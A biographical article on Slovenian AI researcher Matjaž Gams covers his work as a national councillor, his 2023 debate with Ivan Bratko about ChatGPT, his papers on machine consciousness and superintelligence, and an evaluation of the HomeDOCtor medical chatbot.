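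One of his first events as a councillor was about the birth rate. Državni svet's *Obrazec za organizacijo dogodka v dvorani Državnega sveta* (2018), a booking form for the National Council's hall, gives the event's title as "How to prevent the extinction of the Slovenian nation". The date on the form is 24 May 2017, but Gams was not yet a councillor then and the file dates from April 2018, so the event was probably planned for May 2018. He wanted to inform the public about a fertility rate below 1.6 children per woman and to put questions and proposals to the government and the president.

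Gams has kept up this campaign in print. His page at the Jožef Stefan Institute lists white books on demography and ecology, a popular book on the decline of the Slovenes, and a 2025 book arguing that Slovenian farms protect the environment. In his 2022 autobiography he wrote that, on current projections, Slovenes and Croats would die out within 200 years unless something important changed. At 1.6 children per woman, however, about a sixth of the population would remain after 200 years, assuming no migration. Replacing the parents takes about 2.1 children per woman, so each generation would be about 76% as large as the last, and 200 years is nearly seven generations.

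In 2019 he and another councillor, Danijel Kastelic, turned to equipment for disabled people. Slovenia's health insurance covered a standard list of aids, which did not always suit how people lived. For example, a wheelchair user in a hilly area might need a stronger motor to get to work. The two men asked the government to do three things:

- set up a fund to help pay for aids that the insurance did not cover, or change the law on equal opportunities for disabled people to the same end;
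- buy expensive devices, such as robotic exoskeletons costing €50,000 or more, and lend them out;
- set aside money for Slovenian research on such technology.

The National Council backed the proposals on 11 December and asked the government to reply within 30 days (Državni svet, 2019). The third proposal was close to Gams's research, since his department had worked for years on technology for older people.

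His best-documented intervention concerned a research bill that the education and science ministry had opened to public comment in April 2019 and then revised. In *Vprašanja in pobudi glede Predloga zakona o znanstvenoraziskovalni in inovacijski dejavnosti*, Gams (2020) passed on complaints from researchers that the new version would hand the institutes' property to the state and force researchers to retire at 65. He wrote that some unions and policymakers had reportedly agreed on the changes without consulting researchers. He asked for a second round of consultation and for the ministry to show the new text to the National Council. The Council supported him on 22 January 2020.

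A week later the National Assembly took note of the prime minister's resignation, after which the government could handle only routine business. The minister, Jernej Pikalo, replied on 20 February in *Odgovor na Vprašanja in pobudi državnega svetnika dr. Matjaža Gamsa* (Ministrstvo za izobraževanje, znanost in šport, 2020). He wrote that the state already owned the property of public institutes. The first draft would have made the institutes the owners, but the ministry had dropped that article after talks with two other ministries.

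Pikalo also called the claim about forced retirement deliberately misleading. Under the draft, researchers who qualified for a pension could no longer apply to lead projects or programmes funded by the national research agency. They could finish the ones they already led, and then spend up to half of their working time on state-funded projects led by younger colleagues. They could still lead industry and international projects. The draft would have seriously limited older researchers, since much of Slovenia's research funding comes from the agency, but it would not have forced them to retire. Gams had turned 65 in 2019, so the limit would probably have applied to him too.

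A new research law took effect in 2022 with yearly increases in public funding. Gams credits himself with stopping bad versions of the bill and supporting the good one. The Council's documents show that he put the researchers' objections on the official agenda and won the Council's support. They do not show that he stopped the 2020 draft. According to Pikalo, that draft never reached formal talks between ministries because the government had resigned.

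## Statements on AI and present position, up to 2026

Gams began lecturing on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, in April 2017, some months before he joined the National Council. His course lists at the Jožef Stefan Institute also include the subject for the next two academic years. According to the IAS, he gave an invited lecture at the United Nations in Geneva in 2018 on the dangers of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

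The academy's profile also reports that Gams was studying how long human civilisation will last. His answer was 1,000 to 10,000 years, unless people settle other planets, and he took it from a modified Drake equation. The original equation, by the American astronomer Frank Drake, estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending signals that others could detect:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

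R is the rate at which stars form. The next five factors cover how many stars have planets, how many of those planets suit life, and how often life, intelligence and signalling technology appear on them. L is the average number of years a civilisation sends signals.

The profile does not include Gams's modification or his inputs, but one way to get a lifetime from the equation is to rearrange it. If r is the rate at which signalling civilisations arise, then N = r × L, so L = N/r. Suppose humanity is the only such civilisation at present, so N = 1. L is then 1,000 years if a new one arises every 1,000 years, and 10,000 years if one arises every 10,000. But nobody knows r, and if a civilisation arises only once in a billion years, L is a billion years. A range as narrow as Gams's therefore depends heavily on assumptions about how common life and intelligence are. L is also an average over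 all civilisations and measures only how long they send signals, so it is weak evidence of when human civilisation will end.

### Gams' law

In 2021 Gams and Tine Kolenik published *Relations between Electronics, Artificial Intelligence and Information Society through Information Society Rules*, a collection of 24 "laws" of the information society. Most are other people's, such as Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. One is Gams's own. "Gams' law" holds that the information society doubles fortunes, and that the added fortune can be real or fictitious. He first presented it in 2002, and it was still on his list of questions for doctoral students in November 2025.

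Gams and Kolenik use a story about a remote island to explain why elites grow richer while the average islander ends up with less. The islanders trade pigs and coconuts, and a modern king introduces paper money, with each note worth one pig. If the island has 100 pigs and the king issues 100 notes, its wealth on paper is now 200 pigs, although it still has only 100. If neighbouring islands accept the notes, the king can print more and buy goods abroad. His successor does the same with a digital currency. Gams and Kolenik add that better production keeps the middle class at about the same level.

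The story is a reasonable account of what economists call seigniorage, the profit from issuing money. If the king prints another 50 notes and buys 50 pigs from his subjects, he owns half the herd and they hold more notes. But the story is weak as a law. The doubling comes from counting both the pig and the note that buys it, and the ratio need not be two, since the king could print ten notes or ten thousand. Unlike Moore's law, Gams' law does not predict a number that engineers can check every year.

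Gams and Kolenik saw no motive for hostility between superintelligence and humans, as long as people avoid risky activities such as autonomous weapons. But many warnings about superintelligence do not depend on hostility. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which Gams and Kolenik call the seminal work on the subject, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes systems that harm people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

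### The 2023 debate with Bratko

On 25 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Delo published the joint interview with Gams and his doctoral supervisor, Bratko. Both found the program useful. Gams called it a phenomenal achievement and had told his students and colleagues to use it whenever they wrote or programmed. Bratko said that it produced better Slovene than any other program, despite many Slovenian projects on the language, but that the technology was too simple to be truly intelligent.

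Bratko's main objection was that a large language model contains no explicit representation of what a text means, and so has almost no chance of reasoning correctly and efficiently. He and his students had tested ChatGPT on everyday physics and found mistakes that schoolchildren would not make, such as accepting that the water in a container could stand higher than the rim. He thought more data would not help much, because returns were already diminishing. He saw more sense in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit, logical representations of knowledge, though he conceded that it had not yet produced any breakthrough.

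Gams answered that GPT-4, which had come out that month, could already think twice as well, and compared the program to a child who is still learning. Bratko replied that such a child had little chance of learning anything great. Gams expected the trend to continue and lead to superintelligence. Bratko called this nonsense. Gams then conceded that ChatGPT was not superintelligence, but ranked it as a milestone alongside the first computer victory over a human at chess.

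They disagreed about programming for the same reasons. Gams said that language models could find errors, improve existing code and write new code, so anyone could now "program" by describing a task in ordinary language, as if to a human assistant. Bratko thought it unrealistic to expect ChatGPT to develop larger useful systems by itself, and argued that a program that was bad at physics would also be bad at programming.

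On policy, Kapitanovič recorded more agreement:

- **Autonomous weapons.** Gams said that experts almost all agreed AI should not be used in this way, but that politicians often saw it differently. Bratko recalled a dinner in 2013 at which the AI researcher Stuart Russell compared the field's position to having invented the atomic bomb.
- **Labelling.** Bratko wanted a rule that every computer-generated text must carry a label, because flawless automatic messages would make fraud and political manipulation harder to spot. Gams remarked that people always try to restrict new things, as they had with cars and steam engines. Bratko said that he wanted to remove the harmful effects, not the technology.
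- **The status of AI.** Bratko said that AI would never have the status of a living being. Gams agreed that it should not, but thought the question would need another look once AI passed the Turing test, since people may not simply "switch off" a dog as they would a car.

Later developments have supported Gams's view on programming. By 2026 engineers were using AI agents to write and rewrite large programs, although they still directed the work. Bratko was probably right about the ChatGPT of March 2023, but he underestimated how far the approach could go. Gams had been more cautious in 2021, when he and Kolenik wrote that complex programming still seemed far off for systems such as GPT-3.

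Bratko's point about meaning has held up better. Programming agents run the code that the language model writes, read the error messages and try again, so compilers and tests provide some of the exact checking that he said ChatGPT lacked.

In October 2026 Bratko returned to the subject at a round table in Ljubljana. He said people can judge a machine's understanding much as they judge each other's, by its answers and behaviour, according to Primorske novice's *Umetno inteligenco uporabljata že skoraj dve tretjini prebivalcev Slovenije* (2026). For keeping AI under control, he thought it mattered most whether a system reacts as people would expect from someone who understands the task. He also wanted systems to be able to justify their answers, so that users can decide whether the arguments are convincing, as they would with an expert who might be wrong. This standard is more practical than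 requiring an explicit representation of meaning, though his 2023 water test had already judged the program by its answers.

The larger disagreement, about superintelligence, is still unresolved. At the same round table, Marko Robnik Šikonja said that AI was especially successful in fields with clear rules, such as mathematics, and much less certain on questions about social relations.

### Is ChatGPT conscious?

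Later in 2023 Gams published a short paper on machine consciousness, *ChatGPT through Tononi's Definition of Consciousness*, in the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Cognitive Science*. He went one by one through the five axioms of neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which are features that every conscious experience is supposed to have.

| Axiom | What it means | Gams's verdict on ChatGPT |
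|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic existence | The experience exists for the one who has it | Probably not met, as there is no sign of self-awareness |
| Composition | The experience has structure and distinct parts | Varied structure and outputs, but seemingly no conscious quality |
| Information | Each experience differs from other possible ones | Specific answers, but no conscious choice |
| Integration | The experience is a unified whole | Processing combines into one output, but probably not into one experience |
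| Exclusion | The experience has definite limits | Gives some answers and not others, but perhaps not through conscious choice |

He concluded that ChatGPT matches most of the axioms in how it operates but has no conscious experience. He judged each point from his 50 years in the field and also asked ChatGPT for its assessment. Its answers mostly matched his, and where they differed he followed his own view. ChatGPT's answers add little, because its developers train it in how to talk about itself. Gams himself wrote that the answers seemed largely hand-crafted.

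A bigger problem is that the argument is close to circular. For four of the five axioms, Gams found a match in ChatGPT but discounted it because ChatGPT lacked conscious experience, which was the point he had set out to test. To decide whether a system is conscious, Tononi turns the axioms into requirements for physical systems and uses a quantity called Φ (phi), which measures how far a system's parts affect one another as a whole. On this basis, he and his supporters argue that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever program they run. Gams reached a similar conclusion without calculating Φ or analysing the hardware.

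The paper also discussed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. Gams thought that ChatGPT might fool laypeople for a short time, but that specialists would easily recognise it by its inconsistencies and lack of understanding and emotion. He allowed that this could change, citing the philosopher David Chalmers's view that serious candidates for consciousness may well exist within a decade.

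A year later, in *Intelligent Revolution*, Gams (2024) wrote much more boldly of the "emergence of human-like properties such as consciousness" in advanced GPT models. He cited as support a paper that he and Sebastjan Kramar had published that year, but he offered no new test. Elsewhere in the text he made the weaker, more defensible claim that the models "simulate" aspects of human cognition. The change in his language is therefore better evidence of his growing enthusiasm than of any discovery about the models.

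### HomeDOCtor

In the 2024 paper, Gams also announced that a team at the institute was about to donate a "home doctor" system to all Slovenians. The system, a medical chatbot called HomeDOCtor, went into use across the country at the end of that year. *Evaluating a Nationally Localized AI Chatbot for Personalized Primary Care Guidance* (Gams, Horvat and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 143,000 people in Slovenia had no personal physician.

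HomeDOCtor relies on existing language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and supplies them with Slovenian medical texts through a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The developers first split a national manual of family medicine, treatment protocols and similar material into short passages. A program turns each passage into a long list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. When a user describes a problem, the system turns the question into a vector as well and compares it with the stored ones by cosine similarity:

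similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system picks the three to five closest passages and sends them, with the question and about 250 lines of instructions, to the language model, which writes the answer. To comply with data protection law, HomeDOCtor deletes everything at the end of the session, so users have to re-enter their medical history each time.

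Gams and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, the systems had to diagnose patients from 100 short descriptions in an international collection. Two versions of HomeDOCtor got 99 right, but ordinary ChatGPT-4o was close behind. The differences between the top systems were not significant, so this test does not show that the Slovenian material helped.

The second test used 150 multiple-choice questions in Slovene, mostly on internal medicine, from study materials at the University of Ljubljana. Two final-year medical students scored the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

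| HomeDOCtor version | Correct | Compared with | Correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 136 (90.7%) | ChatGPT-4o | 121 (80.7%) | 0.0135 |
| o3-mini-high | 140 (93.3%) | ChatGPT o3-mini-high | 131 (87.3%) | 0.0789 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 116 (77.3%) | Gemini 2.0 | 107 (71.3%) | 0.2352 |

Gams and colleagues made three comparisons, so they required a p-value below about 0.0167, and only the first comparison met that threshold. Their statistical test treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both systems answered the same questions. A test that compared the answers question by question would probably have given a stronger result, since systems built on the same model tend to fail on the same questions. The Gemini comparison is less useful because it mixes two versions of the model.

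HomeDOCtor did better in all three pairs, so the Slovenian texts probably help with Slovenian exam questions. Adding them to ChatGPT-4o brought 15 more correct answers. The choice of model matters too, since switching from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT o3-mini-high without the texts brought ten more.

The study did not follow real patients to see whether they received the right advice. Gams and colleagues report overwhelmingly positive feedback from users but give no figures, and they tested usability only informally. They also reviewed wrong answers only informally. They found no dangerous advice, and most of the mistakes were too cautious, such as sending someone to a doctor for a condition that would pass by itself. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers were assessing their own system. No measurement supports the claim that HomeDOCtor finds serious cases that people might otherwise neglect.

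The notice for Gams's lecture *Superintelligence is coming* goes further, crediting HomeDOCtor with reasoning comparable to an IQ of 150. On the usual scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 2,300 scores that high. The 2025 study did not measure IQ and compared HomeDOCtor only with other AI systems, not with doctors or students. A score of 90.7% on a medical exam cannot be converted into an IQ, especially when the system can look up relevant passages before answering. The figure may come from an IQ test of one of the underlying models, but it would then describe that model, not HomeDOCtor.

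### Superintelligence as a rescue

Gams gave the undated lecture at the university in Skopje, probably in late 2024 or later, because it describes HomeDOCtor as already in use. He suggested that superintelligence might arrive within the next few years. He drew on the American futurist Ray Kurzweil and expected "tectonic changes" in society, with large improvements in education, healthcare and public administration. His main worry was that society adapts too slowly to the tools it already has.

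Gams had put little weight on the dangers of AI for some time. In the foreword to the 2023 Information Society multiconference, he and Mojca Ciglarič listed the existential threat from AI among common misconceptions. They wrote that nobody had offered a reasonably coherent scenario in which, for example, a GPT a hundred times smarter could endanger people. This was an overstatement, since Bostrom had set out such scenarios in detail in a book that Gams had cited two years earlier. One can argue that these scenarios are unlikely, but Gams and Ciglarič did not discuss them. In 2024 Gams accepted the need for ethical guidelines and regulation, as long as the rules mainly encouraged research and did not add bureaucracy.

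In *Artificial Intelligence Might Save Us*, a chapter of *Exploring Digital Legal Landscapes* (Logos Verlag, 2025), Gams argues that human civilisation will end in disaster unless superintelligence rescues it as a "symbiont", a partner that lives closely with humans. The idea builds on the 2024 paper, in which he wrote that AI was advancing while human society stagnated under "decadent ideologies", and that people were already merging with their phones and other devices. It also fits his long-standing concern about falling birth rates.

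In the earlier estimate, the way out was to settle other planets, and now it is superintelligence. But if civilisation has at least 1,000 years left, people could spend decades making sure that superintelligence is safe before they build it. The argument for building it soon requires either a much shorter estimate or good reason to think that the risk from superintelligence is small. His 2021 remark about the lack of a motive for hostility is not enough to show that the risk is small.

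No statement by Gams on superintelligence dated 2026 has been found, and Primorske novice does not name him among the speakers at the October 2026 round table.

### Present position

As of December 2026, Gams is a researcher in the Department of Intelligent Systems, which Mitja Luštrek has headed since 2024. He also edits Informatica and sits on the board of SLAIS.

He probably also leads the department's agent group. The notice for the Skopje lecture describes him as leading the "Department of Intelligent Systems (Agent Group)", which looks like an old description with the new post added in brackets. The group's page at the Jožef Stefan Institute covers HomeDOCtor and lists many of Gams's publications but does not name a leader, so the institute has not confirmed the title.

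Pages that still call him head of the whole department are out of date. The engineering academy's profile, for example, also describes him as the current national councillor for science and lists no publications after 2019.
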